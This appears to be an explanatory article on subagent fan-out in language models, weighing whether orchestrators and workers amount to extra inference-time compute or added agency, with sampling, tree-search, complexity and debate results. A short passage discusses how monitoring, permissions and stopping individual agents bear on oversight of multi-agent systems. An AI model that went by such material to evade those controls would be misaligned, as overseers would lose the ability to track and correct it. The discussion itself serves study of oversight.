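# Subagent fan-out: more inference-time compute or more agency?

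## What is subagent fan-out, and why is it called extra compute?

In subagent fan-out, one running instance of a language model starts several workers at once, gives each a part or a version of a task, and combines their results. The instance that starts the workers is called the orchestrator, and the workers are called subagents. Each subagent has its own instructions and its own context window, which is the text a model instance can read at once, including its own earlier output. Subagents may run on the same model as the orchestrator or on a cheaper one. As of late 2026, the main coding assistants offer fan-out as a built-in feature, and research tools and mathematical projects use it too.

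Developers describe subagent fan-out either as a way to use more computation on an answer or as a team with a manager, assignments and reports. Their choice of description affects how they measure and control these systems.

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Developers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Several ways of using more of it are older than subagents. In a chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Best-of-n draws n independent answers and keeps the one that a scorer or checker rates highest. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent of several independent answers. Tree search extends several partial solutions step by step, scores them,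 and develops the promising ones further.

A chain of thought is a single thread, a sequence of model calls that each read only the task and the thread's earlier output. Best-of-n and majority vote run many threads independently, then use a fixed rule to select an answer. Fan-out also runs many threads and combines their results at the end, but its subagents often have different assignments, and a model writes those assignments and merges the reports.

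### One run, step by step

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has built-in subagents. In the documentation, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for three subagents to review proposed code changes: one to map the code that the changes affect, one to look for real risks, and one to check that the programming framework behaves as the changes assume.

The orchestrator first reads the request and any standing instructions in the project. Local versions of Codex delegate only if the user or one of those instructions asks for it. The orchestrator then issues a spawn call for each worker, which is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The call describes the job and can specify a model and a level of reasoning effort. The worker inherits from its parent whatever the call and the settings leave unspecified, including the rules on which files it may change. Developers can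 also define types of worker in advance. In OpenAI's example, the mapper runs on a fast model, the risk reviewer runs on a stronger one at high effort and is told to avoid comments on style, and the third worker has a tool for searching documentation. All three can read files but not edit them.

The workers now run in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) explains that each Codex subagent keeps its own conversation, so the risk reviewer never sees the mapper's reasoning. But all of them work in the same container on the same folder, so if a worker with permission to edit a file changes it, the others will find the edited version. Workers that write code at the same time can therefore interfere with each other, so OpenAI recommends starting with jobs that mostly involve reading.

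When a worker finishes, it sends back a summary and keeps its search results and logs out of the main conversation. Codex waits for all the requested summaries. The orchestrator can then give a worker further instructions or write the combined answer. Because that answer is based on the summaries, it will miss any problem that a worker found but left out, unless the orchestrator goes back to the files.

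Here the user chose the three jobs. Lyu and colleagues instead let the orchestrator delegate and decide how many workers to start and how to divide the work. Self-chosen structure is a division of work that the model decides during the task, rather than one a developer fixes beforehand.

Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product, follows much the same pattern. According to Anthropic, the model spawns a subagent with an ordinary tool call, like the ones it uses to search files or run commands. A subagent normally starts with its own instructions and a few facts about its environment. It can start subagents of its own, up to a depth limit. It cannot ask the user questions, because the software removes the tool for doing so from every subagent.

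Running workers in parallel shortens the wait without lowering the cost. Independent subtasks finish in the time of the slowest one, as Anthropic points out in its developer documentation. If three workers need four, six and ten minutes, the user waits ten minutes but pays for twenty minutes of work. The whole job can't finish faster than its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. In the code review, that chain is the orchestrator's first reading, the slowest worker and the final merge.

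### Where the compute view comes from

The compute view is that fan-out is another way to use inference-time compute and adds no agency. The usual evidence for it is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). The system answers research questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the agent would lose text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, which each search, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent reads the reports and decides whether to start more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

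In a blog post about the system, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, while the later system typically started three to five at once.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. When the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the list and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Anthropic says such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

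Anthropic backed this with an analysis of performance on BrowseComp, which tests how well browsing agents find obscure facts. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. Anthropic also found that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

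The 80% figure is the share of variance in performance that token use explains, which leaves 20% unexplained. In a linear fit with token use as the only predictor, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. Higher token use was therefore closely associated with better performance in the data that Anthropic analysed, and the token count alone could have predicted most of the differences in score. This is strong but limited evidence for the compute view.

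The variance analysis does not show that 80% of the gain from subagents came from tokens, because the analysis and the 90.2% gain come from different tests. The 90.2% is also a relative figure, so it could describe a rise from 30 points to 57 or from 10 to 19. Nor does a correlation show whether using more tokens improves an agent's results or getting good results leads it to use more tokens. An agent that finds a promising lead keeps going and uses more tokens, while one that gives up early uses few and scores badly.

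A further difficulty, which matters more for the choice between the two views, is that token use and the arrangement of agents changed together. Dividing fifteen by four gives a team about 3.75 times the tokens of a single agent. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports the same ratio. If an arrangement helps by making more tokens usable, the analysis would attribute that benefit to tokens, even if a single agent with the same allowance could not have used them. Epoch AI thinks something like this was happening. It attributes many of the gains to the extra tokens, but adds that spending as many in one context would take long-context abilities that the models of 2025 lacked. The variance figure cannot separate the effect of the tokens from that of the division of labour that made room for them. Separating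 them requires a compute-matched comparison, in which each system may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or money.

Tokens also differ in how much they improve results. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did. In its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and attributes the increase to duplicated context, messages between agents and summarising results. In one experiment, agents with separate roles as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Fan-out can still be understood as extra compute, but only if we count the tokens spent on the problem itself rather than the total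 used.

By October 2026 Anthropic had become more reserved about subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several enterprise deployments a single agent with skills (packaged instructions it loads when needed) frequently did better than a design with subagents, and often cost less and answered faster. The company still recommends subagents when one context window fills up and performance measurably drops, when several tasks need fresh contexts in parallel, or when a single agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. This advice fits the 2025 explanation, since these are mostly limits on how much one instance can handle well, but it undercuts any simple rule that more workers give better answers.

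### A new direction for scaling

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who formerly led an AI team at the Chinese company Baidu, presents parallel agents as the next in a series of ways to improve AI systems. His letter to readers, *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, lists the earlier ones as more training data, more computation in training, and more computation at test time. Ng argues mainly that parallel agents save time. A reasoning model produces its tokens one after another, so a longer chain of thought means a slower answer, whereas parallel workers can generate many more tokens without much extra delay. Falling prices per token make the extra tokens affordable. Ng also concedes that dividing a complex task among agents is hard, as it is for a manager of human engineers.

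Anthropic's two claims about the speed of multi-agent systems are compatible because they make different comparisons. In 2025 it reported that running agents in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, compared with running the same kind of team in sequence. *Building multi-agent systems* says that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent, which does far less work in total, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

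OpenAI applies Ng's idea in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, by putting longer thinking and more subagents on the same scale. Users choose a level of intelligence from light to max, and at those levels they have to ask for subagents. The next level, Ultra, uses the highest reasoning effort and also lets the model delegate without being asked.

### A budget or a set of actors

The agency view holds that delegation, or some kinds of it, makes a system more of an agent than extra compute alone would, where agency is roughly the capacity to pursue goals by acting. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure in Anthropic's account, because those figures concern test scores. Token use might explain a system's scores even if the way it uses those tokens makes it a different kind of system. Unlike ten extra samples in a majority vote, an orchestrator decides which jobs to create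 and writes the instructions for them, and its workers may then change files or call outside services.

The compute view fits some arrangements of subagents better than others, as Epoch AI's examples show. In xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, several instances attempt the same task, which is close to ordinary sampling. In Anthropic's research system, the workers pursue separate questions but don't change a shared environment. In Claude Code, one instance can change code that another is editing, and the two can conflict. The compute view fits Grok 4 Heavy well and is hardest to apply to Claude Code.

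Those who call fan-out extra compute reply that a single agent with the same tools could also edit those files, one after another. In their view, the ability to act comes from the tools, and fan-out only lets the actions happen sooner and in larger numbers. The subagents also usually have no goal beyond the one in the message that started them.

The distinction affects how people manage such a system. If more workers are like a longer reasoning budget, people need to watch cost, accuracy per token and the point at which more tokens stop helping. A safety tester would raise the budget, see what the system can do, and otherwise treat it as the same model. If more workers are like more actors, someone has to decide what each may access, record what each did, monitor the messages between them, and know which one to stop.

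Current products treat subagents partly as extra compute and partly as separate agents. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, as further reasoning would, but each subagent can have its own permissions. In the command-line version of Codex, a background subagent can send the user an approval request, which the software labels with the thread it came from.

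Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as actors throughout. The company expects many more encounters between agents in shared codebases and markets, and warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. This supports the agency view less than it may appear to, because agents that meet in a market can work for different owners, while subagents under one orchestrator serve a single request.

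### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run with published figures produced OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce unbounded speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and write to others in their group. Producing a version of the proof that a computer can check took another 17 hours.

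The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million. The model that did the work is unreleased, so the true cost may be quite different.

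If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens, and a single instance writing at the same pace would have needed a century to write the total. This is an extreme case of Ng's point about waiting. The agents wrote roughly 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of the tokens went to work rather than communication.

However, OpenAI's staff did much of the orchestrating. They gave some groups the versions of the problem that ask for a proof of smoothness and others the versions that ask for a proof of breakdown. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

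## Can delegation be reduced to sampling, tree search or a longer chain of thought?

If fan-out is only another way to use inference-time compute, an older method given the same amount of compute should be able to replace it. The answer depends on whether the replacement must match fan-out's success rate, total computation, or running time.

### What sampling can do

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^n, which researchers call coverage. Best-of-n sampling achieves this success rate if a checker always picks out a correct answer when there is one. With such a checker, a model that succeeds one time in ten would solve the task 65% of the time with ten attempts and 99.5% of the time with fifty.

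Independence is a strong assumption. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula is only an upper bound when the success rate varies from problem to problem. For example, a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%. The formula predicts 99.9% coverage after ten attempts, but actual coverage stays at 50% however many attempts the model makes.

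Choosing among extra samples also keeps the output fairly close to what the model would have written anyway. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs by at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm. That is 1.84 nats for 16 samples, and doubling to 32 adds only 0.66. Many papers had treated this formula as the exact distance until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can never move the distribution by more than log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

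A cruder bound is that drawing n samples makes any given answer at most n times as likely, because the system can only return an answer it has drawn. An answer that the model writes once in a million attempts is still very rare with 16 samples. Delegation differs from sampling because the orchestrator writes new instructions. A worker told to look only for memory leaks may write things that the original prompt would almost never have produced. But a single chain of thought can do this too, by writing out a sub-question and then answering it.

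A majority vote needs no checker, but it helps only where the right answer is the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote over 16 samples, with a coin toss for ties, is right 79% of the time. Suppose instead that the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Sixteen samples will include the right answer in 99.7% of cases, but the wrong answer is more likely to win the vote, and adding samples makes that even more likely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this pattern in practice. The share of problems with at least one correct sample came close to 100%, while majority votes and learned scorers stopped improving before 100 samples.

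Most real checkers are better than none but not perfect. A test suite, for example, can pass a faulty program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, with n samples, accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most n times the rate at which the checker accepts them. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, 16 samples lose at most 1.6 percentage points, so a small budget works almost as well as it would with a perfect checker. With a large budget, the success rate reaches a limit that more samples cannot raise.

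### A task in five parts

Suppose a task has five parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.6. A run that attempts each part once succeeds only if all five come out right, which has a probability of 0.6^5, or about 8%. Sixteen runs contain 80 part-attempts. If a perfect checker evaluates only finished runs, the best of 16 succeeds about 73% of the time.

The same 80 part-attempts could instead be divided into 16 for each part, with a perfect checker for each part. All 16 attempts at a given part fail with probability 0.4^16, less than one in two million. The chance that any of the five parts remains unsolved is about two in a million. Best-of-16 does so much worse because it discards a whole run when one part is wrong, even if the other four are correct.

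The calculated gain would be the same if one instance made all the attempts instead of five workers. That instance could try the first part until an attempt passes, then do the same for each later part, and would need about eight part-attempts on average. If it restarted the whole task after every failed run, it would need about 13 runs on average, or 64 part-attempts.

The gain depends on the checking, as variations on the example show. For cases with a faulty checker, the table assumes that the system keeps the first attempt that passes.

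| How the system uses 80 part-attempts | Chance that all five parts are right |
|---|---|
| 16 whole runs, perfect check of finished runs | 73% |
| 16 whole runs, check that passes one wrong run in ten | 43% |
| 16 attempts per part, perfect check of each | over 99.99% |
| 16 attempts per part, check that passes one wrong attempt in ten | 72% |
| 16 attempts per part, majority vote between two possible answers | 30% |
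| 16 attempts per part, no check, one picked at random | 8% |

An orchestrator that divides a task and accepts every result unchecked does no better than a single run. If the checkers are equally faulty, checking each part works better than checking whole runs. But if the part checker passes one wrong attempt in ten, checking each part has no advantage over best-of-16 with a perfect checker.

The example also assumes that correct parts fit together. Two pieces of a program can each pass their own tests and still disagree about the format of the data that passes between them, so something has to check the whole program too. The example further assumes that all parts are equally hard. If one part succeeds only 5% of the time, 16 attempts solve it with probability 56%, so the whole task succeeds at most 56% of the time. A sensible rule is to stop working on a part once an attempt passes and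 give the remaining attempts to the unsolved parts. The four easy parts then use about seven attempts, and the other 73 solve the hard part about 98% of the time. An orchestrator might well allocate attempts this way, but a few lines of ordinary code could do the same.

### Tree search gets the same gain

Tree search divides a problem into steps and checks them without delegation, by scoring partial solutions and continuing only the best. If it keeps k partial solutions, tries b continuations of each, and needs D steps to reach a full solution, it generates about k × b × D candidate steps.

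In the five-part example, a tree search could make 16 attempts at the first part, keep one that passes, make 16 attempts at the second part from there, and continue to the fifth. This uses the same 80 part-attempts as five groups of workers and has the same chance of success. It takes longer because it works through the parts in order, while the workers could attempt them all at once. But it can handle parts that build on one another, which workers starting at the same time cannot.

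*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the comparison. The task is to produce one particular string of D binary digits from a generator that writes 0 and 1 with equal probability. On average, this takes 2^D × D calls to the generator if the checker can judge only complete strings, but 2D calls if it can judge each digit as it appears. For five digits, the difference is 160 calls against 10, and for twenty digits, about 21 million against 40. Both cases use one generator and one checker, so the exponential saving comes entirely from checking along the way.

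The checker in this theorem must determine whether a partial answer can still lead to a valid complete one, not just whether it looks right so far. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect checker for the proof, but in their experiments they trained an imperfect one and let the generator erase its last few tokens and try again after a rejection. This improved accuracy when a code model wrote test cases for Python functions. An orchestrator that reads a report and sends the worker back does a similar job, and it helps only to the extent that it can tell a promising intermediate result from a bad one.

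### Running the workers one after another

A worker without tools is much like a function call in a program. It receives text, returns text, and has no other effect. If an orchestrator starts three such workers at once and none of them reads another's output, a program could instead run them one at a time, each in an empty context window. This would change only the waiting time, and every possible set of reports would be exactly as likely as before.

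A stronger version of the argument puts all the work into a single context. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this type for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They represent a multi-agent system as a graph with one node for each agent at each time step. The number of nodes (size) represents total computation, and the length of the longest path (depth) represents running time. They show that every multi-agent protocol has an equivalent of the same size, up to a constant factor, in which a single agent simulates each of the original agents in turn.

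This theorem is the strongest formal support for the compute view. One thread can compute anything that a group of workers without tools can, in about as many steps. But the theorem only shows that some transformer could do this, and a trained model may not. A model that does the second worker's job with the first worker's notes in its context may repeat the first worker's mistakes, whereas a worker with a fresh context cannot see them.

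The single context also has to hold everything the workers would read. For ten workers reading 100,000 tokens each, that is a million tokens, five times the window of the lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system. In a transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the context length, as *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) points out. Ten separate contexts of length L need attention computation proportional to 10L², while one context of length 10L needs 100L². The theorem doesn't include this tenfold difference because it treats every step as equal.

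Models make poorer use of long contexts, even when the text fits in the window. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues hid a fact in documents of various lengths and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to find it. When several copies each read the whole document and voted, accuracy fell as the document grew. When each worker read one section and passed on what it found, accuracy held steady. A single instance could have read the sections one by one, clearing its window each time, so the result is stronger evidence for small contexts than for multiple agents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues add that a manager with many workers can become a bottleneck because it has to read every report, and they suggest merging reports in stages.

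Delegation also saves time. One instance writing all the tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would match it in total computation but would take a century to produce the proof.

### The critical path and Amdahl's law

The time parallel workers save depends on the critical path. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work has to run in sequence and w workers divide the rest evenly, the job runs 1/(s + (1−s)/w) times as fast as with one worker. With a sequential share of 20%, three workers make the job 2.1 times as fast, ten make it 3.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than five times as fast.

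Uneven jobs reduce the gain further. In the earlier example of workers that need four, six and ten minutes, suppose the orchestrator also spends two minutes reading the request and three minutes merging the reports. The whole job takes 25 minutes if the workers run one after another and 15 if they run in parallel, because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest worker. The sequential share is again 20%, but the job runs only about 1.7 times as fast.

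Some tasks leave very little room for this kind of saving, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show for simple cases. To decide whether a string of N binary digits contains an odd number of ones, w workers can each count the ones in their own section and then combine their results in pairs. This takes roughly N/w + log w steps, so a thousand workers could process a million digits in about a thousand steps, but the number of messages grows with the number of workers.

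When different workers hold the facts needed to answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", no worker can look up the boss until another has returned the friend's name. A question with k such links needs about k rounds in the worst case. Adding workers makes it possible to search a larger body of facts, but it doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

### Why more samples cannot replace serial depth

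A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent operations before it writes the next token. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power this adds.

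Without intermediate steps, transformers can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Under standard complexity assumptions, that class excludes deciding whether a directed path connects two points in a network. Letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the input length adds little to what they can solve. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly modified transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

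Running more short chains in parallel does not add depth in this way. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length stays within TC0, so it can't solve every problem that one long chain can. In their test problem, the system must decide which of two endpoints is connected to a starting point.

They sharpen the result with a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point. Suppose the network is two separate paths of length 100. A run of 99 lookups always finds the answer, but a run of 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote over a million of those short runs. On networks with detours and junctions, a run that is moderately too short does slightly better than chance, but the number of runs a vote needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar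 trade-off in experiments with trained models, where offsetting a small cut in the length of the chain took many more samples.

Combining workers' partial results can avoid this trap. One worker could follow the path from the start and another from one of the endpoints, each for about half the distance. An orchestrator that reads both reports can see whether the two halves meet, whereas a vote would count only the workers' two guesses. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove a gap like this for counting ones. If each chain can grow only with log N, a vote needs more than polynomially many voters, while N workers that pass along partial results get the exact answer. Fan-out that merges partial results therefore does not reduce to majority voting, even in theory, but it does reduce to a single chain of about N steps, which takes far longer to run.

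For some problems, merging would not help much either. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) contrast easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill many squares independently, with a hard one, where each square depends on others. The total work may be the same, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it in a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. They hypothesize that many important problems, including mathematical question answering and the simulation of many moving bodies, are inherently serial, and that progress on them requires more sequential steps. If they are right, no practical number of subagents will make the hardest cases quick.

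The paper limits its claim to the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most practical examples, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A developer can't use the theory to predict whether a particular coding task will divide well.

Experimental results are mixed, which fits these limits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of dependent steps. Majority voting, given as many tokens as chain of thought had used, helped only slightly and performed far worse than chain of thought. The same paper notes that voting is highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. A longer chain of thought also doesn't always mean deeper reasoning. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that earlier studies had not shown that off-the-shelf models do better by revising their own answers than by sampling new ones,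 because the revisions tend to return to the same few answers.

### Sorting systems by what each call reads

The differences so far depend largely on whether one line of work can use what another has found. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems at equal cost, bases its definitions on this distinction. "More samples" means several independent threads of one call each, combined by a fixed rule such as a vote. "More thinking" means one long thread. A mixture of the two, such as a vote over several long threads, still counts as non-communicating because no model call reads another thread's output. A system counts as "more agents" if at least one call can read another thread's output.

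Ordinary fan-out counts as "more agents" because the workers read the orchestrator's instructions and the orchestrator reads their reports. Whether tree search counts depends on how the branches are scored. It does if a model reads all the branches and compares them side by side, but not if a fixed program or an outside checker scores them, because then no branch is given the contents of another.

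"Agent" here refers to message-passing, not agency. The smallest system in the class draws k samples, then makes one more call that takes them all as input and writes the answer. Replacing a vote count with that call changes the label from "more samples" to "more agents", although no part of the system has gained a goal or any freedom to act. A single thread that spent a whole day editing files in pursuit of a goal would still count as "more thinking". Showing that message-passing adds nothing to accuracy would therefore not refute the agency view.

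For questions of accuracy, though, the classes are useful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi defines a frontier as the best accuracy that any non-communicating system can reach within a given compute budget. A team's advantage over one quick answer is then the gain from compute (the frontier minus the quick answer) plus the gain from coordination (the team minus the frontier). Suppose a quick answer is right 60% of the time, the frontier at the team's budget is 72%, and the team scores 70%. The team is ten points better than the quick answer, but compute accounts for a gain of twelve and coordination for a loss of two. In practice nobody knows the frontier exactly. A team that scores below a non-communicating baseline that uses no more compute is certainly below the frontier, but beating such a baseline doesn't show that the team is above the frontier.

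*PACE* also includes a proposition about workers that share some context and may each hold private evidence. If the private evidence, taken together, reveals nothing about the right answer beyond what the shared context does, exchanging messages cannot add information about that answer. This applies to five copies of a model with the same prompt. The evidence has to be taken together because pieces that are useless separately can be informative in combination. Suppose three workers each hold one random binary digit, and the task is to say whether the number of ones is odd. Any one or two of the digits give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

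The proposition assumes that no tool or outside checker supplies feedback, and that an ideal reader extracts everything the text contains. A real model may well do better after working further on the same text, and exchanging messages is one way to organise that work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore draws no conclusion about whether debate or sampling does better at equal tokens. On this account, communication can help when workers have different evidence, when an outside checker reliably rejects wrong changes, or when different models make different mistakes.

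### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to argue for the single agent. In their argument, Y is the right answer, C is the full context, and M is the set of messages that workers produce from C and pass on. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, holds that processing C cannot create new information about Y. Therefore I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

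Tran and Kiela express this in terms of error rates. P(C) is the lowest error rate any method could achieve from the full context C, and P(M) is the lowest any method could achieve from the messages M alone. Someone who has C can generate the messages from it and apply the best method for reading them. So P(C) can't be higher than P(M), and an ideal single agent with the full context does at least as well as the team. This is similar to the earlier argument about running the workers one after another, but it concerns information instead of steps.

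The proof is valid, but it applies to an ideal reader of C. Suppose a single agent reads a 300-page contract and overlooks a clause on page 212, while a worker assigned to twenty of those pages reports it. The agent learns about the clause from the report, whereas an ideal reader would already have known about it. Tran and Kiela state this limit. The inequality compares the messages with C, so if the agent effectively works from a degraded version of C, it doesn't show how the messages compare with that version. Their tests support this point, since a chain of workers overtook the single agent when Tran and Kiela corrupted the text heavily enough.

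The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out. A large number determines its prime factors, so a list of them adds no information in the information-theoretic sense, but it can save the recipient an enormous amount of computation. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which system does better with the same number of thinking tokens. When Tran and Kiela tested this, single agents mostly matched or beat the teams.

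The argument has a different problem when workers bring in new evidence, because it requires M to be a function of C. If a worker opens a web page or runs a program, its report depends on what it found as well as on C, and can contain information about the answer that C lacked. Tran and Kiela exclude tools from their study, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists parallel tools and isolated environments for running code among the ways around their bound.

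New evidence gives the agency view only limited support, because a single agent with the same tools could open the same pages and run the same programs. The inequality would then apply to that agent's context, including the new evidence. The team's only remaining advantages would be speed and the length of each context.

That reply works as long as the tools are read-only. If workers can edit shared files, the order of their actions matters, and running the same jobs in sequence may produce different files. The workers' edits also remain after they finish, unlike a function call that only returns text.

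## On questions answered by reasoning alone, do subagents beat equal compute?

When a model needs only the question and its own reasoning, a team usually does no better than a single agent or a majority vote with similar compute. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this, although one found that well-tuned teams were up to 2.7 percentage points more accurate. The experiments are attempts to separate the effect of a team from the effect of its extra tokens, which was not possible with Anthropic's 2025 variance figure.

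### Choosing a fair baseline

Papers on multi-agent systems often compare a team with one greedy answer, which a model writes by choosing the most likely token at each step. This mixes the effect of teamwork with that of extra compute. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls and read each other's messages from the second round on. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a debate of this size beat one greedy answer by 16 points, but it used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers.

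To separate the two effects, most researchers hold some resource equal, but they choose different ones. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, match the number of agents, comparing five debaters with a vote over five answers. Tran and Kiela cap the thinking tokens, which are those used for intermediate reasoning, not for the prompt or the final answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts every token that a system reads or writes. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compare estimated running times. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, hold nothing equal. They use a five-sample vote as the baseline and report how much money each system cost. The teams cost up to ten times as much.

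The choice of measure matters because a team can appear to use little compute by one measure and a lot by another. For example, an agent that reads four long messages and replies with one line uses many tokens in total but few thinking tokens.

### Five debaters and their first answers

Choi and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven question sets ranging from arithmetic to medicine. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set, average accuracy was 67.0% for a single run, 74.7% for a vote over five answers, and 71.5% for a two-round debate among five agents.

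Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses these figures to split debate's apparent gain in two. Debate looks 4.5 points better than a single run, but voting alone adds 7.6 points, and the debate then loses 3.1 of them (all before rounding). The baseline is hard to object to because the vote counts the debaters' own first answers, so it needs no compute beyond what every debate uses before any debater reads a message.

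More than half of debate's average loss comes from one combination, Qwen on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Across all 14 combinations, voting won seven, debate won six and one was a tie. So on most of these questions, debate was about as accurate as voting but used more compute. Accuracy fell in longer debates, to an average of 69.1% after five rounds.

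The version closest to an orchestrator did worst. In each round, a central agent reads the others' answers and writes the updated one. After two rounds, this version averaged 63.2%, less than a single run. The models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might merge reports much better.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each agent shifts its belief towards whatever its peers answered. The model works like an urn of coloured balls, where someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each colour's share may rise or fall, but on average it stays the same. A round of debate can likewise move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, and on average these shifts cancel out. In the experiments, the accuracy of individual agents did stay nearly flat from round to round.

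The model leaves out the possibility that an agent recognises a better argument, which is the main reason to hold a debate. To estimate how much that ability could help, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing a correct answer. Five rounds of debate then raised Qwen's average to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. This method requires the answer key, but a reliable outside checker would have a similar effect.

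### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions that require several linked facts. One was FRAMES, and the other was the part of MuSiQue whose questions take four steps. They ran Qwen3 30B, a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, Flash and Pro. The single agent received the whole thinking budget for one call. The five team designs divided the same budget among their workers:

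- In the sequential design, a planner lists steps and workers carry them out in order.
- With parallel subtasks, a planner writes roughly independent subtasks, workers solve them at once, and an aggregator merges the results. This is the closest to ordinary fan-out.
- With parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the full question.
- In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
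- In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

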